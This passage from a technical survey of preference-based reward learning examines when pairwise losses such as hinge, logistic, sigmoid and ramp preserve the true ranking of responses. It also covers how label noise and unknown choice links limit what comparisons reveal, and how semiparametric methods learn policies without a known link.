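| 1, 0, 0 | 0.803 | 1.000 | 0.578 | 0.794 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.803 | 0.755 | 0.867 | 0.808 |

The tie between a and b is the unique joint minimizer. If we start from the scores 1, 1, 0 and raise a's score by a small amount $\delta$, the expected loss on a against b falls by $(2p-1)\,\delta = 0.197\,\delta$. But the gap between a and c now exceeds 1, so widening it no longer lowers the loss when a wins, and it still raises the loss in the 28.9% of comparisons that c wins. The loss on that pair rises by $0.289\,\delta$, so separating a from b increases the total loss.

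With the original rewards of 3, 1 and 0, separating the responses does lower the risk. The same step reduces it by $0.762\,\delta$ and adds back only $0.047\,\delta$, and the joint minimizer is 2, 1, 0. The order is right, but the fitted gaps are equal although one true gap is twice the other. All these scores are whole numbers because minimizing the hinge risk is a linear program of a type that always has a whole-number solution, so the loss in effect sorts responses into tiers one unit apart. Responses of similar quality are likely to share a tier, particularly where labelers disagree a lot.

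Researchers on ranking knew about this problem long before RLHF. Gao and Zhou study the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose item $x$ is positive with probability $\eta(x)$. Given that exactly one of two items is positive, the chance that it is the first is

$$\frac{\eta_1(1-\eta_2)}{\eta_1(1-\eta_2)+\eta_2(1-\eta_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\tfrac{\eta_1}{1-\eta_1} - \log\tfrac{\eta_2}{1-\eta_2}\right).$$

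This is the Bradley–Terry model with the log-odds of being positive as the reward. Only the pair weights differ from the example above. Gao and Zhou show that the hinge loss is inconsistent for the AUC, and their proof also uses three items, two of which end up tied. They credit Uematsu and Lee (2011) with an earlier proof.

### When a smooth loss keeps the order

Gao and Zhou also show that a pairwise loss is consistent with the AUC if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses meet these conditions.

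Their argument also works for equally sampled pairs. Suppose a is better than b, but the reward function that minimizes the risk scores b at least as high as a. At a minimum, the derivative of the risk with respect to each response's score must be zero. Against any third response, a wins more often than b does, but its score lead is no larger than b's. Both facts make a's derivative lower than b's, because the slope of a convex loss never decreases. The comparison between a and b also adds a negative term to a's derivative and a positive term to b's. The two derivatives therefore can't both be zero, so this reward function can't minimize the risk.

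The argument requires a differentiable loss, equal sampling, and a better response that does at least as well as the worse one against every third response. The hinge loss is not differentiable at 1, and in the counterexample the gaps between a and c and between b and c are both exactly 1. The squared hinge loss is differentiable everywhere. On the same data it gives a, b and c scores of 0.429, 0.238 and 0, which are in the right order, and the ratio of the a–b gap to the b–c gap is almost exactly the true value of 0.8.

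Gao and Zhou suggest rounding off the corner of the hinge loss between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. This restores the order for any positive $\epsilon$, but only by a small margin. In the counterexample, a leads b by about $1.6\,\epsilon$, which is 0.016 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01. A small training error could easily reverse the order.

The squared loss can also misorder responses when some pairs are compared more often than others. Take four responses w, x, y and z with true rewards 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose they compare w with z, x with y and y with z ten times as often as the other three pairs. The squared loss then gives w a score of 1.05 and x a score of 1.10, relative to z, although w beats x 73% of the time. This happens because the squared loss adds up differences in win rates along chains of comparisons. Two moderate wins (x over y,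 y over z) add up to more than one near-certain win (w over z), because no single win can count for more than 1. The loss is calibrated, every pair appears in the data and a minimizer exists, so the example refutes Theorem 2 with a reversal instead of a tie. The logistic loss would rank all four correctly under any sampling, since its loss link matches the choice link.

The problem is harder with more general preference data. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, allow each comparison to have its own weight and assume no underlying reward. They find that common convex losses for pairwise comparisons are inconsistent even when there is little noise, and that minimizing a consistent loss is in general computationally intractable. They propose first combining many people's comparisons of the same items, for instance by averaging them, and then fitting the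 scores. This is hard to apply to a dataset with a single labeled pair per prompt.

### Why the sigmoid and ramp losses escape

With a symmetric loss, the best score for a pair is whatever minimizes $\varphi$, regardless of $p$, as long as the more often preferred response comes first. The sigmoid loss decreases toward zero as the score grows. The ramp loss, $\max(0, \min(1, \frac12 - \frac12 v))$, reaches zero at $v = 1$ and stays there. Such losses never penalize a gap for being too wide, so they avoid the conflict between pairs that arises with the hinge loss. Multiplying the true reward by a large enough number makes the gap in every correctly ordered pair as wide as the loss requires. One reward function can therefore attain all the pointwise minima together, or come arbitrarily close, and Nishimori and colleagues' proof works for these losses.

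However, the loss no longer fixes the sizes of the gaps between scores. With the ramp loss, the scores 2, 1, 0 and the scores 100, 1, 0 have equal risk. The sigmoid loss has no minimizer, because wider gaps always lower the risk a little, so the scores grow until something else stops them, such as the end of training or a limit on the model's output. In an experiment with images of digits, Nishimori and colleagues clipped the scores to between −20 and 20. With that limit, the sigmoid loss would give the running example's responses scores of 20, −0.25 and −20. The true gaps of 2 and 1 would become 20.25 and 19.75, values that come almost entirely from the clipping.

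The unhinged loss, $1 - v$, is symmetric but does not level off, and its risk has no lower bound. If we clip the scores to a fixed range, each response gets the highest score if its wins outweigh its losses and the lowest score otherwise. In the running example, a gets the highest score, while b and c tie at the lowest. In the digit experiment, the rewards were the digits themselves, so this loss should split them into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. It would then correctly order the 25 pairs with one digit from each group and guess on the other 20, for an accuracy of 78%. Nishimori and colleagues report 77.7% for the unhinged loss on labels without added flips, compared with 91.2% for the sigmoid loss.

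The sigmoid and ramp losses also have the drawback of being nonconvex. The sigmoid loss has a slope of only −0.007 at a score difference of −5, so gradient descent hardly corrects a pair that the model has badly misordered.

### Random label flips

The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that random label flips don't change the minimizer of a symmetric loss. Nishimori and colleagues prove the stronger result that flipping each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, multiplies the risk of any reward function by $1-2\varepsilon$ and adds a constant. The flips therefore preserve the ranking of reward functions by risk, so the best one a small model can represent stays the same even if that model can't reach the overall minimum.

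The logistic loss has no such property, but it can still rank responses correctly when labels flip. If 20% of labels flip in the running example, the log-odds of the three pairs fall from 2, 1 and 3 to 0.99, 0.57 and 1.22. The first two no longer sum to the third, so the fitted gaps are wrong. But a still beats c more often than b does, and by the argument for smooth losses, the logistic loss preserves the order as long as labelers compare all pairs equally often. Symmetric losses should therefore rank better than the logistic loss mainly when sampling is uneven or when the model or data is limited.

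Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to label flips that depend on which response comes first in the pair. They argue that swapping the two responses also swaps the label, so the two flip rates average into one. This is correct if the order within the pair is random. But suppose a stronger model's response always comes first, and labelers who would have chosen the second response switch to the first 40% of the time. A first response that should win 30% of comparisons then wins $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 58\%$ of them. Both flip rates are below one half, as the result requires, yet a symmetric loss will rank the worse response higher. Nishimori and colleagues motivate the extension with an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality, which seems to be this case. Randomizing the order wouldn't help there, because the bias depends on which model wrote the response,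 not on its position.

They also acknowledge a further limit, that annotators probably mislabel similar responses more often than dissimilar ones. This matters less than one might expect for the sigmoid and ramp losses, because with unlimited data they need only the majority label for each pair to be correct. That holds if every pair's flip rate is below one half, even if the rate varies between pairs.

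### A proper loss can reverse the order too

The logistic loss is proper and smooth, but these properties don't guarantee that it preserves the order of responses when labelers depart from the Bradley–Terry model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers labelers who examine some pairs more carefully than others. In this model, the log-odds of a choice are the reward gap times an attention multiplier, which may differ from pair to pair. A nearly even split between two responses can therefore mean that they are about equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to notice.

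Xing's example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, so the log-odds of preferring B to C are $5\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small and positive. The log-odds of preferring A to either B or C are only $\epsilon$. In every pair, most comparisons favor the better response. Yet if all pairs are sampled equally, minimizing the logistic loss ranks B above A, with rewards of about $2.67\,\epsilon$ for A, $3.33\,\epsilon$ for B and zero for C.

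The reversal persists for larger values of $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The logistic fit gives A, B and C scores of 0.98, 1.11 and 0, which implies that A beats B only 47% of the time, and more data wouldn't change this.

The argument for smooth losses doesn't apply here because it requires the better response to do at least as well against every third response, and A does much worse against C than B does. B loses narrowly to A, but this counts for less than its big win over C. The squared loss also ranks B above A, since B's average win rate is higher. The sigmoid loss would get the order right, because it depends only on which response the majority prefers in each pair, and here those preferences form a consistent ranking.

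It is hard to say how often this happens with real labels. Xing tested whether giving each model a single score could explain votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no reward can represent made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% only one time in 20, so the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for these votes. But the misfit is small, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and Xing notes that it could come from pooling many prompts and voters instead of from attention. The test also doesn't show that the fitted ranking puts any two models in the wrong order.

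### Models that cannot separate near-synonyms

All the failures so far concern exact minimizers. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask what a developer can conclude from a loss that is merely close to its minimum. They look for a guarantee of the form

$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \Gamma(\text{excess loss}),$$

where both excesses are relative to the best model in the class (with a correction for limited model classes), and $\Gamma$ is non-decreasing and continuous at zero. Theorem 4.3 states that for certain classes of models any such $\Gamma$ is at least 1 everywhere. Since a ranking error can't exceed 1, the guarantee is empty.

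Mohri and Zhong call the critical condition equicontinuity. It holds if, for any positive number, however small, there is a pair of responses whose scores no model in the class can separate by more than that number. Near-synonyms are the natural example. Suppose the limit for some pair is 0.01, and labelers always prefer the first response. The lowest possible logistic loss is 0.688, which a model reaches by scoring the first response 0.01 higher. A model that scores the second response 0.01 higher has a loss of 0.698, only 0.01 above the lowest, but it misorders the pair in every comparison.

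The theorem also assumes that the class can order any single pair correctly and contains the function that scores everything zero. More importantly, the guarantee must hold for every distribution of comparisons, and the proof uses one that consists of a single near-synonymous pair. On a realistic mixture of pairs, a low loss may still imply a good ranking. The theorem also does not show that the exact minimizer is wrong, and in the example it ranks the pair correctly.

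It is also doubtful whether language models meet the condition. Mohri and Zhong say that they do, because networks are continuous, but they also point out that a language model can scale up its scores without limit. Such a model can widen the gap between any two responses it scores differently as much as it needs to. Their Theorem 5.5 shows that, for finite datasets with consistent labels and freely scalable scores, driving the logistic loss to zero gives a perfect ranking. The negative result therefore applies to models whose scores are limited by, for example, regularization or a small number of trainable parameters.

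Their remedy is to put a margin $\gamma$ into the loss and train on $\varphi(z-\gamma)$, as SimPO does. Requiring every model in the class to separate every pair by at least $\gamma$ would bound the excess ranking error by the excess loss divided by $\varphi(-\gamma)-\varphi(\gamma)$, which is $\gamma$ for the logistic loss. But a continuous model can't meet this requirement if its preference between two responses changes as the prompt varies, because the gap between their scores has to pass through zero. With the margin in the loss, the factor in the bound becomes $1/\varphi(-\gamma)$, and the bound gains a term that measures how far the model falls short of the margin.

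That extra term undoes the remedy in the case that motivated it. When the largest possible gap is 0.01 and the margin is 1, the term is at least $\varphi(-0.99)/\varphi(-1)$, which is 0.994 for the logistic loss, so the new guarantee is about as uninformative as the old one. An upper bound of this kind can't show that the margin is necessary for consistency, although Mohri and Zhong describe it that way.

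They also use the extra term to compare losses. If the largest possible gap is 1 and the margin is 2, the term is at least 0.62 for the logistic loss, 0.44 for the squared hinge loss and 0.30 for the cubic hinge loss, $\max(0,1-v)^3$. This is an argument for losses that rise steeply on misordered pairs, though it compares upper bounds on the error, not the errors themselves.

A fixed margin also requires a wide gap between responses that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong therefore make the margin proportional to the semantic distance $\Delta$ between the two responses, computed from text embeddings. Their method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), minimizes $-\log\sigma(z - \tau\Delta)$, where $z$ is the preferred response's implicit DPO reward minus the other response's, and $\tau$ scales the margin. Their theorem covers a version that divides each pair's loss by its value at $z = 0$, but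 the training objective omits this division.

A margin that varies between pairs can itself reverse the order of responses. Suppose three equally sampled responses have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and their preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The first and third are near-synonyms with a margin of 0, and the other two pairs have a margin of 2. Minimizing the loss over all three pairs together gives rewards of 1.58, 1.68 and 0, which rank the second response above the first. The plain logistic loss would have recovered all three true rewards exactly. A margin of 2 is large, however, since the average in Mohri and Zhong's main experiments was about 0.7.

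The experiments are more favorable to SA-DPO than the theory is. Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and measured how often it ordered test pairs correctly, over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantically distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Semantically similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
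| Most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The improvement is small overall but large for the most similar pairs, where it was predicted. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a different dataset, SA-DPO gained about two percentage points over DPO in both halves. An automatic judge comparing generated answers to 200 prompts preferred SA-DPO to DPO 58.5% of the time, about 2.4 standard errors above an even split.

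Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 synthetic near-synonymous pairs, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 while SA-DPO reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to DPO enforcing a margin on identical responses, which SA-DPO relaxes. But DPO has no margin, and SA-DPO becomes DPO as the distance goes to zero. SA-DPO also ended with much wider gaps on these pairs than DPO did, 6.3 compared with 1.7, whereas relaxing a margin should make them narrower. The other experiment used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences and a margin of 1. Ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for the squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge loss. People disagree too often for a model to predict 99.7% of their choices on new pairs, so these figures probably measure how closely each loss fitted its training labels.

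## Finding out how much of the reward the comparisons determine

So far the data were good enough and the loss was sometimes at fault, but the data can also be inadequate. If two reward functions predict exactly the same comparisons, no loss and no amount of labeling can distinguish them. Whether that matters depends on how the developer will use the reward. If both reward functions lead to the same policy, picking the wrong one does no harm.

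Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a condition one can check. Let $f$ take a reward function and return the data it would generate in unlimited quantity. Let $g$ take a reward function and return the object the developer is after, such as a policy. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions,

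$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2).$$

The data determine enough of the reward to fix the policy only if every change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the policy unchanged. Checking this requires a list, for each kind of data and each kind of policy, of the changes to the reward that leave it unchanged.

When the choice link $F$ is known, we can invert it to get $r^*(y_1) - r^*(y_2) = F^{-1}(p(y_1 \succ y_2))$. The comparisons therefore determine every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt, leaving only a constant that can be added to all their rewards. Each prompt has its own constant because labelers never compare responses to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for comparing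 the reward of a poem with that of a program.

| Object | Changes to the reward that it ignores | Example of rewards equivalent to 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probabilities, known choice link | a constant per prompt | 13, 11, 10 |
| Policy with fixed $\beta$ | a constant per prompt | 13, 11, 10 |
| Policy with a fixed KL budget | a constant per prompt and one positive factor for all prompts | 6, 2, 0 |
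| Order of the responses | any increasing transformation, which may differ between prompts | 2, 1.9, 0 |

When $\beta$ is fixed, the constants don't affect the policy because they cancel when we divide by $Z$. With a KL budget, the developer sets a limit on the average KL divergence and adjusts $\beta$ until the policy reaches it. In the running example, $\beta = 1$ gives a divergence of 0.77. A developer who had learned the rewards 6, 2, 0 would reach 0.77 at $\beta = 2$ and get the same policy.

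The factor has to be the same for all prompts because the budget is an average over them. Suppose two prompts each have two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and the true gap is 1 for both prompts. At $\beta = 1$, the better response to each prompt has a probability of 73%. If the learned gap is correct for one prompt and three times too large for the other, the policy with the same average divergence gives the better responses probabilities of 61% and 80%. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) bases an impossibility proof on this kind of case, where two sets of preferences agree on the better response to every prompt but weigh the prompts differently.

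Comparisons with a known link are enough to determine either policy in the table, but the order of responses alone is not enough for either. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) makes the same distinction. It shows that two linear reward functions that differ by a positive factor give the same set of regularized policies as the penalty coefficient varies. For reward functions that share only their order, it establishes agreement only for the case without a penalty.

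Assuming a known link also means assuming a known noise level for the labelers. Labelers with rewards 6, 2, 0 and the choice link $\sigma(x/2)$ would produce exactly the data of the running example. The Bradley–Terry model excludes these labelers only because it fixes the noise level by convention, so its rewards are measured in units of that noise.

Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons of this kind contain more information than noiseless ones. If labelers err more often on close pairs, their errors help reveal which pairs are close, whereas error-free labels would reveal only which response is better. They add that this depends on the precise form of the noise and would fail for many other kinds. Recovering the exact reward gaps does require knowing that form, but the comparisons still provide a good deal of information without it.

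### An unknown choice link leaves more than the order

If we don't know the link $F$, we can learn only which response is better from the win rate of a single pair. If b beats c 73% of the time, b is better, but we can't say by how much. *Sign-SZPO* explains a difficulty in its proof by saying that feedback with an unknown link preserves only the sign of a difference in value, which is right for one pair alone but not in general.

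But the same link applies to every pair, so a higher win rate means a larger gap in reward. In the running example, the win rates are 0.731 for b against c, 0.881 for a against b and 0.953 for a against c. With any increasing link, the gap between a and b must therefore be larger than the gap between b and c. That rules out the rewards 2, 1.9, 0, which rank the responses correctly but put a gap of only 0.1 between a and b and a gap of 1.9 between b and c.

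Ordering the gaps is a much stronger requirement than ordering the responses. Taking square roots of the rewards 3, 1 and 0 gives about 1.73, 1 and 0. The responses keep their order, but the gap between b and c is now the larger one. An increasing transformation can stretch one part of the reward scale and compress another, and comparing a gap in one part with a gap in the other will usually reveal the change.

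With only three responses, knowing the order of the gaps still allows the ratio of the a–b gap to the b–c gap to be anything above 1. The true ratio is 2. This uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the policy. With a KL budget of 0.77, knowing only the order of the responses leaves the policy's probability of a anywhere between 24% and 61%. Knowing the order of the gaps narrows this to between 55% and 61%, and the true value is 59%.

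More responses narrow the range of possible ratios. If we add a fourth response, d, with a true reward of 2, then a beats d, d beats b and b beats c equally often, 73.1% of the time. Equal win rates mean equal gaps under any increasing link, so the gaps between a and d and between d and b each equal the gap between b and c. The gap between a and b is therefore twice the gap between b and c, which fixes the ratio at 2. Once we know that certain gaps are equal, we can add them together to measure larger ones, though the unit remains unknown.

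### From the optimal policy to a single-index model

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses this fact to learn a policy without knowing the link. He starts from the policy that maximizes expected reward subject to an average divergence of at most $\kappa$ from the reference policy. His results cover a family of divergences, of which KL is the simplest case. As long as the budget is tight enough to matter, the optimum has the familiar form

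$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta^*},$$

where the budget determines $\beta^*$. In the running example, always answering a has a divergence of $\log 10 = 2.30$, so any budget below that matters.

Write $h^*(y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ for the log-ratio of the optimal policy. As in the derivation of DPO, the true reward is $\beta^* h^*(y)$ plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when we take a difference, so

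$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = F\big(\beta^*\,[h^*(y_1) - h^*(y_2)]\big) = \Psi^*\big(h^*(y_1) - h^*(y_2)\big).$$

Since $F$ is unknown, we can absorb $\beta^*$ into it without loss of generality and call the result $\Psi^*$. At a budget of 0.77, for example, the differences in log-ratio are 2, 1 and 3, and $\Psi^*$ is the logistic function. At a budget of 1.95, the optimal $\beta$ is 0.5, the differences double, and $\Psi^*(t)$ becomes $\sigma(t/2)$.

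Econometricians call this a single-index model. The prompt and its two responses affect the choice only through one number, the index, which an unknown increasing function turns into a probability. Econometricians have studied such models of binary choice since the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to estimate a few coefficients. Kallus wants to learn the policy instead, so he can let the index come from a neural network whose parameters the data could never determine.

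DPO is the special case in which the developer declares $\Psi^*$ to be the logistic function with a chosen scale. Without that declaration, one has to show that fitting the comparisons still leads to the right policy.

### Why an increasing relabeling of gaps must be linear

Suppose another reward function $r$, with its own increasing link $G$, predicts every preference probability correctly. Then $F(\text{true gap}) = G(\text{gap under } r)$ for every pair. If $F$ is strictly increasing, we can invert it, and each true gap is $m(u)$, where $u$ is the gap under $r$ and $m = F^{-1} \circ G$ is increasing.

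Now take three responses. Under $r$, let the gap between the first and second be $u$ and the gap between the second and third be $v$, which makes the outer gap $u+v$. The true gaps are $m(u)$, $m(v)$ and $m(u+v)$. They come from a reward function too, so they must also add up:

$$m(u) + m(v) = m(u+v).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and it rules out most rival rewards. The same equation appeared earlier as the condition for a loss link to match the choice link, where it ruled out most losses.

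To solve it, set $u = v = 0$, which gives $m(0) = 0$. Adding $u$ to itself $n$ times gives $m(nu) = n\,m(u)$, and therefore $m(u/n) = m(u)/n$. So $m$ is proportional to its argument at every fraction of $u$, and an increasing function that does this has no room to deviate in between. It follows that $m(u) = cu$ for some positive $c$. Every true gap is $c$ times the gap under $r$. If we fix one response to each prompt and measure the others from it, we get

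$$r^*(y) = c\,r(y) + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

These are exactly the changes that leave a policy with a fixed KL budget unchanged, so the comparisons determine that policy whatever the link. They don't determine a policy with fixed $\beta$, because $c$ remains unknown.

The argument requires a strictly increasing link. If labelers never made mistakes, every win rate would be 0 or 1, the link could not be inverted, and the comparisons would determine only the order of the rewards.

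### When there are too few responses

The proof also assumes that the equation holds for all $u$ and $v$, which fails when the set of responses is small. Kallus's Theorem 3 therefore requires some positive $\delta$ such that, for every candidate policy, every gap $u$ within its range and every $v$ smaller than $\delta$ with $u + v$ still in range, some prompt has three responses with gaps of exactly $u$ and $v$. Labelers must also have a chance of seeing all three pairs. Covering small $v$ is enough because one can divide a larger gap into small steps.

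The running example is far from meeting this condition. The rewards 2.1, 1 and 0 reproduce all three win rates exactly when paired with any increasing link that equals 0.731 at 1, 0.881 at 1.1 and 0.953 at 2.1. Three responses provide only one instance of Cauchy's equation, $m(1.1) + m(1) = m(2.1)$, and the nonlinear relabeling $m(1) = 1$, $m(1.1) = 2$, $m(2.1) = 3$ satisfies it.

The response d determined the ratio of the a–b gap to the b–c gap only because its reward was exactly halfway between those of a and b. If its true reward is 1.9 instead of 2, no two gaps are equal. We can then tell from the win rates only that the a–d gap is between one and two times the b–c gap, and that the d–b gap is smaller than the b–c gap. This narrows the ratio of the a–b gap to the b–c gap from anything above 1 to between 1 and 3, but doesn't determine its exact value.

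Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, work out how fast the slack shrinks. They place points on a line and record only which of two points is closer to a third. Suppose the points run from 0 to 1, and no place in between is more than $\alpha$ from a point. Then these comparisons determine every position to within

$$2\alpha\left(\log_2\tfrac{1}{\alpha} + \tfrac{3}{2}\right),$$

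up to shifting, rescaling and reversing the line. For rewards, the win rates already settle the direction. At $\alpha = 0.01$, which takes at least about 50 responses, the bound is 0.16, and at $\alpha = 0.001$ it is 0.023. They also prove that one can't do much better in general. Their hard cases are sets of points in which none lies exactly halfway between two others, so that no two neighboring gaps are ever equal. (*Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) proves related consistency results in any number of dimensions.)

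A large gap in the reward values is a worse problem than having few responses. Ellenberg and Jain put half their points between −0.1 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1. Adding 1,000 to every point in the upper group leaves all their comparisons unchanged. The same problem would arise in reward modeling if every response were either a competent answer or a refusal. The win rates would show only that the distance between the groups exceeds any distance within them.

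Gaps from other prompts can fill such holes. Theorem 3 requires a continuum of gaps, which has to come from a continuum of prompts because Kallus assumes a finite set of responses. Real prompts are strings of text, so their gaps can't cover an interval, and the theorem is an idealization. Judging by the result for points on a line, dense coverage should still determine the reward approximately.

The common link is therefore essential, because it lets us compare a gap in one prompt with a gap in another. A weaker assumption is that labelers choose the better response more than half the time, with a noise level that varies from pair to pair. Kallus notes that under this assumption any index with the right signs fits the data equally well, and that there is little hope of recovering more than the signs for anything much more flexible than a linear index.

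Developers can partly check for this. If a is better than b and b is better than c, a common increasing link requires that a beat c more often than a beats b and more often than b beats c. The labelers in Xing's example fail the check because A is better than B, but B beats C much more often than A does.

### Ordering the gaps directly

Estimating a win rate requires several labels for the same pair, or a model that generalizes well from similar pairs. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which shows the winner but not the win rate. Kaufmann and colleagues propose getting the order of the gaps from another source, such as how long the labeler took, since people tend to decide faster when the gap is large.

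ResponseRank groups comparisons that are likely to be measurable on the same scale, such as all those by one annotator. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons by response time, fastest first, and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom. It then fits the reward model so that the winner's lead in score in each comparison follows this ranking, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. The zero item pushes the leads to be positive. When a group has only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary logistic loss.

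On simulated data with Bradley–Terry labels, the correlation between the true and learned sizes of gaps was 0.53 for the ordinary logistic loss and 0.68 for ResponseRank. Shuffling the response times lowered ResponseRank's correlation to 0.26. Sorting all comparisons together, even though the simulated annotators differed in speed, gave 0.38, which is worse than the logistic loss achieved without response times. A signal that ranks gaps correctly for each annotator can rank them wrongly across annotators, much as win rates can when the pairs don't all share the same link.

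### Three learners that do not need the link

Kallus offers three ways to fit a policy when the link is unknown. All three compute an index for each comparison under a candidate policy, which is the log-ratio of one response minus that of the other.

Profiling the link, or PSPO, gives each candidate policy the benefit of the doubt. It sorts the comparisons by index and finds the increasing link that makes the labels most probable. There is a fast way to do this: start with the raw win rates, and wherever the rate falls as the index rises, merge the neighbors and give them their average. The resulting likelihood is the candidate's score, and the policy with the best score wins. In the running example, the true rewards put the win rates in the order 0.731, 0.881, 0.953, so nothing needs merging and the average log loss is 0.379. The rewards 2, 1.9, 0 put them in the order 0.881, 0.731, 0.953.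 The first two have to share a rate of 0.806, and the loss rises to 0.392. (The rewards 2.1, 1, 0 also score 0.379, as they must.)

Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the right policy as the data grow, but does not show how fast. The score can jump when two comparisons swap places in the sorting, so the score is awkward to optimize by gradient steps.

His second learner, OSPO, drops the requirement that the fitted link be increasing. For each candidate policy, it estimates the win rate at each comparison by a smooth local average over other comparisons with a similar index. It then scores the policy by the likelihood of the labels under these estimated rates. The local average estimates the true link at the true policy, and at any other policy it estimates whatever relation holds between index and labels.

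OSPO's main advantage is orthogonality, which means that near the true policy, a small error in the estimated link has almost no effect on which policy scores best. The error therefore enters the final bound only through products of small terms. For simple policy classes, the policy error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons, nearly as if the link had been known. But OSPO also allows a decreasing link, so a policy and its exact opposite get the same score. OSPO has to choose between them afterwards by checking whether the index correlates positively with the labels.

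Ranking pairs, or RSPO, avoids estimating the link. It takes one comparison in which the first response won and one in which it lost, and checks whether the index is higher in the one it won. The share of cases in which it is higher is the AUC, here applied to pairs of pairs. Ordinary ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each index, and on the running example it is 85.5% for both the true rewards and the rewards 2, 1.9, 0. The AUC compares each index with the others. It is 0.904 for the true rewards but 0.871 for 2, 1.9, 0, because these put the a–b and b–c gaps in the wrong order.

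Kallus shows that the index with the highest AUC matches the true one up to an increasing relabeling, or up to a positive factor under the richness condition. RSPO's guaranteed rate is comparable to OSPO's for simple classes but can be much worse for flexible ones. In one example, the error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, so halving the bound would take 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO.

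All three guarantees assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy, and those with rates need a stronger form of the richness condition. If the class is too small, each learner targets its own best approximation, and the three approximations may differ.

They also assume exact optimization, which matters most for RSPO. The AUC is a count, so it has no useful gradient, and the practical version replaces it with a logistic loss on the sum of two winners' leads. Kallus calls this pairs-of-pairs DPO and says his theorem does not cover it directly. He suggests closing this gap with results such as Agarwal's, which bound the loss of AUC by the excess logistic loss. But the excess in those results is relative to the best index of any kind, and by the matching condition a reward function can attain that index only if the choice link is logistic, up to scale. With any other link, the excess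 never goes to zero and the bound never becomes tight. This agrees with Kallus's experiments, in which the practical RSPO got worse as the link moved away from the logistic.

### Setting the scale with a KL budget

None of these learners determines the overall factor, so the developer has to supply it. After training, Kallus uses a fresh set of prompts to compute the learned policy's average divergence at different values of $\beta$, then picks the value at which the divergence meets the budget. The divergence falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, so this is a one-dimensional search, and it needs no new labels. The error from using $m$ prompts instead of all possible ones shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

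What remains is the error in the shape of the reward. Kallus measures it after choosing the best factor $a$ and the best constant $b(x)$ for each prompt $x$:

$$\rho(h) = \inf_{a>0}\Big(\mathbb{E}_x \inf_{b(x)} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(a\,h(x,y) - b(x) - h^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

His Theorem 2 bounds the error of the recalibrated policy by a constant times $\rho$. Recalibration therefore removes the effect of a pure scale error, but not that of a shape error.

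After recalibration, it is hard to sample whole responses exactly from a language model's policy. The policy with the new $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\,\pi_\theta^{\,1/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model. The suggested shortcut mixes the two models' next-token scores in the same proportions. This doesn't account for how choosing a token affects the total weight of its possible continuations, so the shortcut works well only if the trained model has stayed close to the reference.

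### Learning from signs alone

*Sign-SZPO* takes a different route and never tries to recover the reward. It improves a policy by trial and error:

1. Shift the policy's parameters a short distance in a random direction.
2. Generate a batch of $D$ outputs from the old policy and a batch of $D$ from the shifted one, and ask a labeler which batch is better. Repeat this $N$ times.
3. If the shifted policy wins the majority, move in that direction. Otherwise move in the opposite direction.

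The link must be strictly increasing, smooth and symmetric between the two sides, with a positive slope at zero. The labeler is assumed to judge a batch by its average reward, and expected reward must change smoothly with the parameters.

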